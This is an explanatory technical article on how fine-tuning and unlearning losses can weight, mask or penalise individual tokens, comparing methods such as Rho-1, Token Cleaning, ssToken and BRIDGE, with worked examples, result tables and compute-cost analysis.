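# Choosing which tokens a language model learns from in fine-tuning and unlearning

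## How a fine-tuning loss divides among tokens

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token at a time. Tokens are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and at every position in a text the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train a model on a very large body of general text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set chosen for some purpose, which can add a skill, a manner of answering or new facts. Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove something from a model, such as a private detail or the steps for making a pathogen, without damaging its other abilities.

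Fine-tuning and unlearning both use a loss that is a sum with one term for each token, and these terms can be weighted differently. In a sentence that states a fact, a word or two usually state it and the rest supply the grammar. It seems natural to train only on the words that state the fact or, in unlearning, to make only those words less likely. Whether this works depends on how well we can identify those words and on whether the model keeps facts and grammar separate enough for the choice to matter.

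### The loss of a token and its gradient

A token is one occurrence at one position, so a text with five commas has five comma tokens and a single vocabulary item behind them. If the model, given everything earlier in the text, assigns probability p to the token that really comes next, the token loss is −log p, with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right token, 0.69 at even odds, and it grows without limit as p approaches zero. The cross-entropy loss of a text with n tokens is the sum

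L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ).

Each training step computes the gradient of L, which is how much L would change with a small change in each of the model's parameters. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers L.

In the example sentence "Mara Veld was born in Oslo", the name is the prompt, and the loss covers the four words after it, each counted as one token. The sentence and the probabilities are invented. Before training, the model has no information about Mara Veld, so it predicts the grammar well and the city badly. After training, it has memorised the sentence.

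| Token | p before | Loss | 1 − p | p after | Loss | 1 − p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| born | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| in | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Sum | | 4.14 | 1.20 | | 0.34 | 0.32 |

"Oslo" makes up 94% of the loss at the start. After memorisation, the total loss is much smaller, "Oslo" makes up a little under half of it, and its loss is close to that of "born". The important word is therefore easy to find by its loss before the model has learned the fact but hard to find afterwards, when unlearning takes place.

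The columns headed 1 − p show how strongly each token pushes up the logit of the correct item. A logit is the raw score that the model's last layer produces for a vocabulary item. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total, so the loss of a token is −z + log Σ exp(z_v), where z is the correct item's logit and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes out the derivative of this loss with respect to each logit, which is p − 1 for the correct item and the item's own probability for every other item. A training step therefore pushes the correct logit up in proportion to 1 − p and every other logit down in proportion to that item's probability. Badly predicted tokens have the largest 1 − p, but this value cannot exceed 1, while the loss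 has no upper limit. This is why "Oslo" has 94% of the loss but only 82% of the summed 1 − p values.

These pushes act on the model's output, and the network transforms them on the way back to its parameters. The general pattern seems to survive. *ConfPO* (2025) reports that in preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, most tokens had very small gradients and a few had very large ones, mostly those the model had predicted with low confidence. The push towards one token can also spread to similar tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) traces the gradient for the sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907" through the output layer and finds that the push towards "1907" also goes to neighbouring years, and part of the push towards "May" goes to "Maya" and "Mayhem". Training on "Oslo" may well raise the probability of other cities a little too.

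Knowledge tokens are words like "Oslo" that state the content in question, and fluency tokens are words like "was" and "in" that any competent text would have in the same place. This working distinction is doubtful for some words. "Born", for example, is grammar, but it also distinguishes this sentence from one about where Mara Veld died. Each fluency token pushes weakly, but there are many of them. With nineteen fluency tokens at p = 0.93 for every "Oslo", their pushes sum to 1.33, against 0.98 for "Oslo". *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026), a position paper, argues that common phrases can use up the training in this way before a model learns the rare words that matter. How far that happens depends on whether the many small gradients point the same way or cancel, which can't be determined from the sum of their sizes.

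### Weights, masks, penalties and removal

Most methods for treating tokens unequally fit one formula:

L = (w₁ℓ₁ + w₂ℓ₂ + … + wₙℓₙ) / Z,

where ℓ is the token loss, w the token weight, and Z a number that sets the overall scale. Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey, use a version with a further weight for each training example. The formula covers three interventions. A fourth, deleting text, lies outside it, and people easily confuse it with masking.

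A weight between 0 and 1 shrinks a token's gradient in proportion without changing its direction, so a model that trains on "Oslo" at weight 0.1 still moves towards p = 1, only more slowly.

A loss mask sets a token's weight to 0. The masked token adds nothing to the loss but stays in the context, so predictions of later tokens still depend on it. In the example, "Mara Veld" is masked, but the model still learns to predict "Oslo" after that name. The probability of a masked token can also change, because training on other tokens updates parameters that all positions share.

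A penalty is a negative weight on a token's loss, so training lowers the token's probability. Many unlearning methods start from this idea. Because of the factor 1 − p, a bare penalty pushes harder as the token becomes less likely. The push against "Oslo" is only 0.15 at p = 0.85, but it rises to 0.98 at p = 0.02, when the token is already unlikely. A penalty can also affect other tokens. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) uses the inner product of two tokens' gradients to tell whether training on one helps the other. When the inner product is positive, rewarding the first token raises the second's probability and penalising the first lowers it. Penalising "born" in a sentence about Mara Veld can thus make "born" less likely in sentences about other people.

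Removing text from a training example also takes it out of the context, so the model must predict all later tokens without it. If "Mara Veld" is removed from "Mara Veld was born in Oslo", the model trains on "was born in Oslo" and learns at most that Oslo is a common birthplace. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) makes the same point about training on responses without their instructions, which teaches the model which responses are likely in general but does not directly teach it which response belongs to which instruction.

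Liu, He and colleagues (2026) used removal, masking and weighting on the same data in *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents*. They had models carry out tasks with a written guide in the context, then fine-tuned the same models on the records of successful runs with the guide removed. The models learned the tasks but referred to the missing guide in 12% to 46% of test runs. Masking the sentences that mentioned the guide cut these references by 72% to 95% without reducing task success. Giving those sentences a lower weight instead left more of the references, as one would expect if a small weight only slows learning.

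### The denominator

The divisor Z changes the size of the training step. Suppose a mask keeps only "Oslo" out of the four tokens. Dividing by the full length, 4, leaves a push of 0.245 on the correct logit, the same as in ordinary training with an averaged loss. Dividing by the number of selected tokens, 1, makes it 0.98. If the second version does better than ordinary training, the reason may be that it dropped three distracting words, or that it took a step four times as large on "Oslo".

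Published methods normalize the loss differently. *RHO-1* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) divides it by the number of selected tokens. Liu and colleagues divide it by the number of all target tokens, so the unmasked tokens keep the scale they had before masking. *SAGE-OPD* (2026) rescales the loss in each batch so that the average weight is close to one. The stated reason is that a gain is otherwise hard to attribute to the selection.

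*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) tested both denominators in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Each mask kept 20% of the tokens, so dividing by the number of selected tokens instead of the full length made the updates about five times as large. One mask selected tokens at which the model's attention concentrated on a few earlier positions, and training on these worked well with either denominator. The other selected tokens at which attention was widely spread, and training on these went worse with either denominator. When the divisor was the full length, the updates were too weak to teach the model much. With the smaller divisor, the gradients spiked and training became erratic.

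Adam and its relatives, the usual optimisers for language models, divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. This largely cancels a constant factor in the loss, but not a factor that varies from batch to batch. Nor does it cancel one that shifts the balance between two losses trained together, as when unlearning combines a loss on the texts to forget with another on the texts to keep. The effect of a varying factor can be mistaken for an effect of the data. *Rethinking Length-Based Training* (2026), a study of models for speech tokens, found that a way of grouping examples into batches lowered perplexity (the exponential of the average token loss) by 0.175. The benefit disappeared when the loss was divided by a fixed number instead of the batch's own token count.

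### Masking the prompt

The most common loss mask is used in instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on pairs of a user's prompt and a good response. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives response tokens a weight of 1 and prompt tokens a weight of 0. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason, which is that the model's job is to answer, and loss on the prompt wastes gradient on predicting the prompt and may lead the model to memorise it.

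In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tested the ordinary mask against other prompt and response weights. They fine-tuned five models on three datasets, varying each weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which produced 525 fine-tuned models. Averaged over five benchmarks, the ordinary mask was not the best setting for any of the fifteen combinations of model and dataset. The best setting beat it by 6.55% on average, with gains ranging from under 0.5% to 20%.

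This is weaker evidence against the ordinary mask than it seems. The mask had 34 rivals in each comparison, and the winner was chosen using the same benchmark scores that then measured its advantage. On individual benchmarks, a prompt weight of zero was still the best of the six values tested in 32 of 75 cases. Chatterjee and colleagues also divide the loss by the number of tokens with non-zero weight, so raising the prompt weight from 0 to 0.2 adds every prompt token to the divisor and reduces each response token's contribution. When the prompt weight is 0, lowering the response weight only rescales the loss. Some of the gain may therefore come from what amounts to a better learning rate. The grid does support the claim that full weight on all tokens is a poor default, since that setting was best in only one of fifteen combinations.

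### Masking tool output

An agent is a model that acts through tools. It runs a search or a terminal command, receives the output as text, and continues. The record of a session therefore mixes tokens the model wrote with tokens from outside. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, states the common rule that the loss should cover only the model's own tokens, because it makes no sense to reward or suppress text the model did not choose. The tool output stays in the context, and *ReToolSQL* (2026), on agents that query databases, notes that later steps have to draw on it.

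Search agents scored higher when training masked the retrieved passages, excluding them from the loss. *Search-R1* (2025) used RL to train models to answer questions with a search engine, with and without this mask. For a model with 7 billion parameters, average accuracy over seven question sets was 43.1% with the mask and 34.3% without it. For one with 3 billion, it was 30.3% with the mask and 26.2% without it. *ZeroSearch* (2025) found a smaller difference in the same direction, 36.1 against 34.5. The mask also helped in *SSRL* (2025), where the model wrote the "search results" itself, so the benefit cannot come only from excluding text the model didn't write.

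Terminal agents give the opposite result. *ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) kept the RL loss on the agent's commands and added an ordinary prediction loss, with a weight of 0.05, on the terminal's output. On the TerminalBench-2.0 benchmark, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from 2.70% to 5.17% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 5.17% to 10.79% for a 14-billion-parameter one. At a weight of 0.1 the gains stalled or reversed, and at 0.2 some runs degenerated into commands with predictable but useless output.

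In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) changed the mask one stage earlier, while the model was still imitating recorded sessions. They trained two versions of each model on the same 50,000 sessions, one with loss on the actions only and one with loss on the terminal output as well. Terminal output made up about 45% of all tokens. The two versions scored about the same before RL. After identical RL, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 7.2% of tasks on the first attempt if it had trained on the output and 5.6% if it had not. The 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse on first attempts if it had trained on the output (11.0% against 12.3%), but it solved more tasks within sixteen attempts (27.0% against 23.6%). These differences are only suggestive, because there were just 89 tasks and the standard errors were around half a point for first attempts and above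 one point for sixteen.

The search and terminal results are compatible because the unmasked tokens received different losses. The search experiments used the RL loss, which makes a retrieved passage more or less likely depending on whether the final answer happened to be right. The terminal experiments used a plain prediction loss, which teaches the model what a command does.

### Three meanings of "signal"

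Papers on token selection often say that some tokens carry the signal, and they mean at least three different things by it.

The size of a token's gradient is easy to measure and has some bearing on learning. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, training on the fifth of tokens with the largest loss contributions produced slow improvement, while training on the smallest fifth produced almost none. But a token can keep producing large gradients without its loss ever falling. Lin and colleagues followed individual tokens through continued training on mathematical web pages and found that loss fell clearly for 26%, stayed low for 51%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) lists typical examples of hard-to-learn tokens in tool output, including ID numbers and random strings. Because a high loss doesn't show that a token can be learned,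 Lin and colleagues rank tokens by excess loss, which is a token's loss minus its loss under a second model.

Another meaning is a gradient that serves the goal of the training. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *TIP*, derive what the ideal token weight would be. Let φ be the inner product of a token's average gradient with the gradient of the goal, and M the average squared length of the token's gradient. To a first approximation, a step with weight w on that token improves the goal by ηwφ, where η is the learning rate, and costs η²βw²M/2 through overshooting, where β bounds how sharply the loss surface curves. The best balance is

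w = φ / (ηβM).

A gradient at right angles to the goal gets a weight of zero, however long it is. The derivation neglects interactions between tokens, and nobody can compute φ exactly, so practical scores approximate it. Under the formula, a token's usefulness depends on the goal. The gradient of "Oslo" points toward the goal of answering questions about Mara Veld, but it is close to noise if the goal is to write grammatical biographies.

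The last meaning is a token's effect on what the model later does. The only direct test is to train twice, with and without the token's loss, and compare the results. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers followed by justifications. Training on the justification alone, with the answer masked from the loss, gave higher accuracy than training on both. The gain was 0.8 to 4.2 points and appeared in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks.

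Tokens that seem to serve only as formatting can matter a good deal. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) describes a model that trained on its own output with token-by-token feedback from a teacher model. When training masked only the markers that open and close a tool call, 4,424 of 15,441 calls contained malformed data. When it masked the whole call, including the content, 33 of 11,905 did.

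Training twice for every candidate token takes too much compute, so researchers estimate each token's effect from gradients. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates for whole training examples corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of changing the data. Single tokens may be a better unit. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) looked for the source of a behaviour that a model had learned in RL. The gradient of a whole response did not locate the source, but the gradient of the one trigger token pointed towards it in all three training runs, with cosines between 0.11 and 0.30.

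## Scoring tokens by comparing two models

A high loss alone does not show whether a model can learn a token. Excess loss addresses this by subtracting the token's loss under a second model, the reference model, from its loss under the model in training. If the reference model predicts the token much better, the token is predictable and the model in training can still improve on it. Lin and colleagues applied this idea to the tokens of large language models in 2024. They called the method selective language modelling and the resulting models Rho-1, and the later fine-tuning methods build on their version.

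### Excess loss

Because each loss is a negative logarithm, excess loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give the token:

excess loss = −log p + log p_ref = log(p_ref / p).

Suppose a reference model has trained on texts about Mara Veld and gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.60. The model in training still gives each token the probability it did before learning the sentence.

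| Token | p | Loss | p_ref | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| was | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| born | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| in | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Oslo | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.60 | 0.51 | 3.40 |

"Oslo" scores high because the reference model assigns it thirty times the probability that the model being trained does. The other three words score near zero because the model being trained already predicts them, and excess loss can't exceed ordinary loss.

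The subtraction also removes noise. If the sentence ended with a random archive number, and both models gave its first token a probability of 0.001, the loss on that token would be 6.91, far above that of "Oslo". A method that kept the tokens with the highest loss would choose that token first, even though its excess loss would be 0.

The score changes during training. The excess loss falls to 0 when the model gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.60, and to −0.35 at the memorised value of 0.85. By then other tokens rank higher, and training uses them instead.

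Excess loss picks out tokens that the reference model can predict and the model in training can't. It therefore finds the tokens that would teach a model new facts only if the reference model has already learned those facts. If the reference model has no information about Mara Veld either, it also gives "Oslo" a probability of about 0.02. The excess loss is then 0, so it doesn't distinguish the fact from the archive number.

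### From whole examples to single tokens

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, had derived the same subtraction for whole training examples. Their method, RHO-LOSS, draws a large random batch, scores every example in it and trains only on the best few. Ideally the score would be the amount by which training on an example lowers the loss on held-out data, but measuring this directly would mean a separate training step for every candidate. Bayes' rule gives a shortcut. If D is the data seen so far, then

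log p(held-out | D, example) = log p(example | D, held-out) − log p(example | D) + constant.

An example's score measures how well a model predicts the held-out data after training on that example. Up to a constant, the score equals the example's loss under the current model minus its loss under a model that has also trained on the held-out data. Two forward passes, one through each model, can therefore replace the extra training step.

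In practice, the reference model trains on the held-out data alone, and it can be small. Mindermann and colleagues used a single reference model with 62% accuracy to select training examples for five image classifiers. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million web photographs with unreliable labels, RHO-LOSS reached the target accuracy in 18 times fewer steps than random batches, and its final accuracy was 2% higher. In controlled tests with corrupted labels, methods that chose examples by high loss or large gradients picked mostly the corrupted ones.

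Lin and colleagues changed the method to score tokens instead of examples, and they trained the reference model on curated text instead of a random held-out sample. With curated text, the excess loss also reflects the curators' taste. A reference model trained on a random sample of web pages learns to predict whatever is common on the web, including forum signatures, while one trained on good mathematical writing predicts mathematics well and signatures badly. Most of the tokens Rho-1 kept were in fact mathematical.

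For mathematics, the researchers first trained a reference model for three passes over 0.5 billion tokens of curated and machine-written text on the subject. They then computed the reference loss of every token in a corpus of mathematical web pages. Finally, they trained a second copy of the original model on that corpus, ranking the tokens in each batch by excess loss and masking all but the top k%.

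Lin and colleagues were motivated by the finding, described earlier, that only 26% of tokens became clearly easier during ordinary training on these pages. They fitted a straight line to each token's loss over training and counted the loss as falling only if the line dropped by more than 0.2, so the 26% depends on that cut-off. A token whose loss went from 0.25 to 0.10 would count as staying low, although the model had improved on it. The figures show where the large changes happen, but they don't prove that the other 74% of tokens taught the model nothing.

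### How much the curated text contributes

Lin and colleagues compared Rho-1 with ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens and tested both on nine sets of math problems, with worked examples in the prompt. Keeping 60% of tokens raised the average accuracy of a 1.1-billion-parameter model from 21.6% to 38.1%, and keeping 70% raised that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 55.8% to 66.2%. In a separate run on 80 billion tokens of general text and code, selecting tokens raised the average score across fifteen benchmarks by 6.8 points.

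Much of the gain in mathematics probably comes from the curated text. Rho-1 benefits from 0.5 billion tokens of it through the reference model, while the ordinary training run never uses them. When Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on the web pages themselves, selection improved the small model's average by only 1.5 to 3.3 points. They also replaced excess loss with the reference model's own loss, its entropy (how widely it spreads its probability over possible next tokens), or both, so the smaller gain may not be due to the change of text alone.

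The fine-tuning results also suggest that good mathematical data can partly replace good selection. After the Rho-1 models and the ordinary ones had trained on the same 69,000 worked solutions, Rho-1's advantage narrowed to 6.2 points for the small model and 2.7 for the large one, though the tests were partly different and allowed the models to run code. The reference model's quality or size seems to matter too. When the 1.1-billion-parameter reference model chose tokens for the larger Llama-2-7B, the average score rose only from 43.5% to 44.4%.

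Selection also had a drawback outside mathematics, because the loss on the unselected tokens rose considerably during training. Lin and colleagues saw no harm from this in their tests, but they suggest adding an ordinary loss on general text as a precaution.

### Token Cleaning

Fine-tuning data are smaller and cleaner than web pages, and the model has often already learned most of the language in them. *Token Cleaning* (Pang, Di and colleagues, 2025) treats token selection as a problem of wrong labels. It assumes that every response token has a true label, 1 if it is worth learning and 0 if it is not, and that ordinary fine-tuning labels every token 1, including those that should be 0.

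Pang and colleagues also score each token by the difference between its loss under two models. One is the base model before fine-tuning, and the other is a reference model, a copy fine-tuned on 10,000 of the 50,000 examples. They rank tokens across the whole dataset, whereas in their comparison Rho-1 keeps the same share of every example. In the sentence about Mara Veld, keeping 60% of the four scored tokens means keeping "Oslo" and one or two fluency tokens. A ranking over the whole dataset could keep only "Oslo", and it could drop a worthless example entirely.

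In a second version, which Pang and colleagues call self-evolving, the reference model is updated during training. They split the data into five parts and train on all response tokens of the first. They then use the resulting model as the reference to choose tokens in the next part, train it on those tokens, and repeat. The last reference model is the final model. This can amplify early mistakes, since a reference model that has become worse at some task will also choose worse tokens for it.

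Their analysis gives a condition under which cleaning should help. Let M be the number of tokens, r the share kept, and δ a small probability of error. Cleaning has the better error bound if it reduces the share of wrong labels by at least

√(2 log(4/δ)) · √(1/M) · (√(1/r) − 1).

With ten million tokens, 60% of them kept and δ = 0.05, the required reduction is about 0.03 percentage points. With enough data, even a slight improvement in the labels outweighs the loss of tokens. However, the theory assumes that tokens are independent. It shows that a good selector would help, but it can't show that excess loss is a good selector, because nobody can observe the true labels.

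Self-evolving cleaning raised the average over seven benchmarks from 49.87 to 53.00 for Llama-3.2-3B, from 56.70 to 59.20 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 54.12 to 55.00 for Mistral-7B. About two thirds of Llama-3.2-3B's gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, and TyDiQA, which has questions in several languages. That model's score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell slightly, from 56.87 to 56.18.

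In another experiment, Pang and colleagues replaced their lightly fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter reference model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which scored 11 points higher on MMLU. The model trained on the tokens Llama selected did no better on MMLU than with the weaker reference, and scored about 14 points lower on TyDiQA. Llama's own TyDiQA score was 21.6, compared with 41.2 for the weaker reference. A good reference model is apparently one that has learned the kind of answer the fine-tuning data contain, even if it is less capable overall.

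### Replacing the reference with an earlier checkpoint

Training a separate reference model takes time, and a suitable one may not exist. *ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the model being trained with an earlier version of itself, by default the model before fine-tuning. It scores each token by subtracting the current loss from the earlier loss, so tokens on which the model has already improved score high.

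This score is highest for tokens that the model has just memorised, whereas excess loss drops a token once the model has caught up with the reference. At the start the two versions of the model are identical, so every token scores 0 and the selection is close to random. If some early steps raise the probability of "Oslo" from 0.02 to 0.10, its score becomes log 5, or 1.61, and the method begins to favour it. At 0.85 the score is 3.75. Qin and colleagues offer the option of updating the earlier version during training, which would reduce this preference for memorised tokens.

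The other half of the ssToken score comes from attention, which lets a model use information from earlier positions when it processes a token. Qin and colleagues sum each response token's attention to the prompt in one of the deeper layers and average it over that layer's heads. A token with high attention to the prompt is more likely to matter for following the instruction. ssToken rescales the loss-based score to between 0 and 1 and gives both halves equal weight.

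On four models, ssToken beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 0.8 to 2.2 points across ten benchmarks. Each half alone also beat it, even the attention half, which uses no second model. As with Token Cleaning, scores on the knowledge tests MMLU and ARC hardly changed, which Qin and colleagues say is because these tests depend on pretraining. The gains came mainly from question answering and instruction following.

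### Token weights in preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the usual method of preference training, compares two models even without token weighting. Its loss depends on the sum of log(p / p_ref) over the tokens of the preferred answer and the same sum for the rejected one, where p and p_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference model give each token. The reference model is normally the model before preference training. Each term is a token's excess loss with the sign changed, and training pushes the sum up for the preferred answer and down for the rejected one. In DPO the reference model limits how far the trained model drifts, whereas in Rho-1 the trained model is meant to match it.

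Ordinary DPO gives every token in an answer the same weight, although a rejected answer may be wrong in only one word. *TIS-DPO* (2024) estimates a separate weight for each token by comparing two models, one inclined towards preferred answers and one towards rejected ones. If the two give a token very different probabilities, that token probably helps to explain the preference. The pair can be one model under opposite prompts, one model fine-tuned on the preferred answers and another on the rejected ones, or two models trained with DPO in opposite directions. Other methods also compare two models to weight tokens for unlearning or for keeping refusals intact.

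### Tests against ordinary training and random masks

To test whether a score is useful, researchers should compare it with a random mask as well as with ordinary training. A random mask leaves the average direction of the gradient unchanged, and dividing by the number of selected tokens restores its size, so training with one is much like ordinary training with a noisier gradient. If a score does no better than a random mask, its choice of tokens adds no benefit.

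*Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Rho-1 selection and random selection on mathematics and code. The table shows these results alongside those for general instructions, which are averages over seven benchmarks in the Token Cleaning study and ten in the ssToken study. The mathematics scores are accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, and the code scores are the share of HumanEval programming tasks solved.

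| Study and training data | Model | All tokens | Random | Rho-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues, general | Llama-3.2-3B | 49.9 | 49.4 | 51.5 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7 | 56.6 | 58.6 |
| | Mistral-7B | 54.1 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Qin and colleagues, general | Llama-3.2-3B | 50.4 | 49.8 | 51.7 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| | Qwen-2.5-7B | 59.7 | 58.7 | 58.5 |
| | Qwen-2.5-14B | 64.5 | 64.6 | 64.8 |
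| Wu and colleagues, mathematics | Llama-3.2-3B | 16.7 | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 22.9 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 49.4 | 45.8 | 47.3 |
| Wu and colleagues, code | Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7 | 35.4 | 35.4 |
| | Gemma-3-4B | 55.1 | 48.0 | 52.2 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.8 | 66.9 | 69.7 |

Rho-1 beats ordinary fine-tuning by more than a point in four of the thirteen rows. All four rows are for Llama models trained on general instructions, from two studies that built their data and reference models the same way. Even these gains are narrow. In the ssToken study, Rho-1 gained 11 points on TyDiQA with Llama-3.2-3B, and without that benchmark its average advantage over ordinary fine-tuning would fall from 1.3 points to about 0.2. TyDiQA scores may be sensitive to the form of an answer, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored barely higher than the untuned Llama-3.2-3B.

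On general instructions, random masks that dropped 20% to 40% of the response tokens lowered scores by at most about one point. This is a reason for caution about the idea that common words crowd out important ones. A method that drops 40% of tokens without lowering scores may have found the useless ones, but dropping tokens at random does nearly as well.

The random masks did much worse in the study by Wu and colleagues, but their random baseline also deleted a quarter of the prompt tokens from the context, because the proposed method shortens prompts too. It is hard for a model to learn the solution to a mathematics problem when a quarter of the problem's words and numbers are missing. Rho-1 kept the whole prompt, so it had to train on fewer response tokens to match the total number of tokens, around 64% by the counts for Llama, against 75% for the proposed method. Learning rates and numbers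 of passes also differed in some cases. On Qwen3.5-9B, random selection used half the learning rate of Rho-1 and two passes instead of three.

Selection looked better for keeping the abilities a model had before fine-tuning. Wu and colleagues averaged four general benchmarks before and after training on mathematics. For Llama-3.2-3B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average from 45.5 to 40.8, while Rho-1 kept it at 44.9 and random selection at 45.3. Random selection may have preserved more simply because it taught the model less mathematics. Only two methods did better than random selection. Both also shortened the prompts, and the better one reached 46.7. Results for the other two models suggest that training on fewer tokens does not always protect a model. For Gemma-3-4B, ordinary training reduced the average from 50.3 to 44.5, and random selection kept only 45.8 while Rho-1 kept 50.1.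 For Qwen3.5-9B, ordinary training lost almost nothing and random selection lost more.

### Whether a token's value depends on the rest of the selection

All the scores so far rate each token without considering which other tokens the method will keep. Wu and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when a method both shortens the prompt and masks tokens in the response. Suppose a problem states that x = 3, and its solution contains the steps x² = 9 and 2y = 10. Keeping x = 3 in the prompt matters if the model trains on x² = 9, but much less if it trains only on 2y = 10. If x = 3 is removed, the step x² = 9 no longer follows from the prompt.

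The paper's method, BRIDGE, selects prompt and response tokens together. It first fine-tunes a copy of the model on about 5% of the data and computes the gradient of the copy's loss on a validation set. A response token scores highly if its gradient points in a similar direction to the validation gradient, with an adjustment that discourages drift from the original model. This score comes close to the ideal weight discussed earlier. BRIDGE then scores the prompt tokens by passing each response token's score back to the prompt tokens it attends to. It picks the best 75% of prompt tokens for the current response selection, then the best 75% of response tokens for that prompt selection, and repeats this four times.

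Wu and colleagues found that the ranking of tokens on one side changed as fewer tokens were selected on the other, until its correlation with the original ranking fell to 0.34. Part of this change is true by definition, because a prompt token's score is a sum over the selected response tokens. The effect on training is better evidence. Compared with choosing each side separately, BRIDGE improved MATH accuracy by 0.34 points when it kept 90% of the tokens on each side, 0.92 at 75% and 1.66 at 50%. These were single runs, and BRIDGE's accuracy varied by about half a point between seeds, so only the last difference is clearly more than chance.

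The claim is narrower than the study's title suggests. Once the prompt is fixed, BRIDGE scores each response token separately, regardless of which other response tokens it selects, so the scores don't show whether two steps in a solution teach the same thing. After scoring, BRIDGE adjusts its selection to favour complete expressions and reasoning steps over scattered tokens. This lowered the total score by 17% but raised MATH accuracy by 0.76 points, again in single runs. The result hints that interactions between tokens matter, and that half an equation may teach the model less than the sum of its tokens' scores implies.

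### Counting the cost

Comparing two models uses computation that could have gone to more steps of ordinary training. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) therefore tested RHO-LOSS under fixed budgets. They trained BERT, an older kind of language model that fills in missing words, for the equivalent of 6, 12 and 24 hours on one standard machine. Time spent on scoring counted toward each method's budget.

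They also made sure each run lowered its learning rate fully by the end. Models usually reach their best performance only after this, so comparing a method's finished model with a baseline still partway through its schedule can make the method look faster than it is.

RHO-LOSS did not improve on ordinary training under these conditions. On GLUE, a collection of language tests, it scored 75.7 after 6 hours, against 77.1 for ordinary training. After 24 hours the scores were 77.8 and 78.3, a difference within the variation between runs. Its validation loss was no lower than that of ordinary training on any of three datasets. Even when Kaddour and colleagues ignored the computation needed for selection, ordinary training matched its performance on later tasks.

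This is strong evidence against RHO-LOSS as a way to speed up language-model training, but it concerns whole examples. RHO-LOSS skips the backward pass, which takes more computation than the forward pass, for the examples it rejects. However, both models must process the entire large batch before training on the small one, as *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (Fan and Jaggi, 2023) explains. Mindermann and colleagues estimate that scoring ten examples for every one selected takes up to 3.3 times as much computation as the training step, even if the reference losses are already available. They counted training steps and assumed that extra machines could do the scoring in parallel.

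Qin and colleagues note that existing token-selection methods don't reduce training time, because a masked token still passes through the model as context. Rho-1's reported speed-ups of five to ten times therefore measure how many tokens the model needs to reach a given accuracy, and they leave out the computation used for the reference model.

A rough calculation suggests that the extra compute can't explain the gains in mathematics. Training the reference model took three passes over 0.5 billion tokens. Scoring 15 billion tokens takes about as much compute as training on 5 billion, if a forward pass is a third of a training step. The total is equivalent to training on another 6.5 billion tokens, or 43% of the main run. Ordinary training on all 15 billion tokens improved the 1.1-billion-parameter model by only 8.2 points, so another 6.5 billion would be very unlikely to add 16.5. A fairer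 comparison would use the extra compute to train directly on the curated text.

The objection is stronger for fine-tuning, because the gains are often a point or two. On Llama-3.2-3B, BRIDGE reduced the final training run from 2.29 to 2.14 GPU-hours by shortening the prompts, but preparation and scoring took another 1.45, bringing the total to 57% more than ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also had the higher MATH score, 16.7 against 16.0, but BRIDGE better preserved the model's general abilities.

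## Scoring tokens by the model's own confidence

Ordinary training already computes the model's prediction at every position, so scores based on that prediction alone need no second model and almost no extra computation. The simplest score is p, the probability of the token that really came next. Another is the entropy of the prediction,

H = −Σ p_v log p_v,

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Entropy is 0 when the model puts all its probability on one item, and log k when it spreads it evenly over k items. It does not depend on which token came next, so a prediction can have low entropy and still be wrong.

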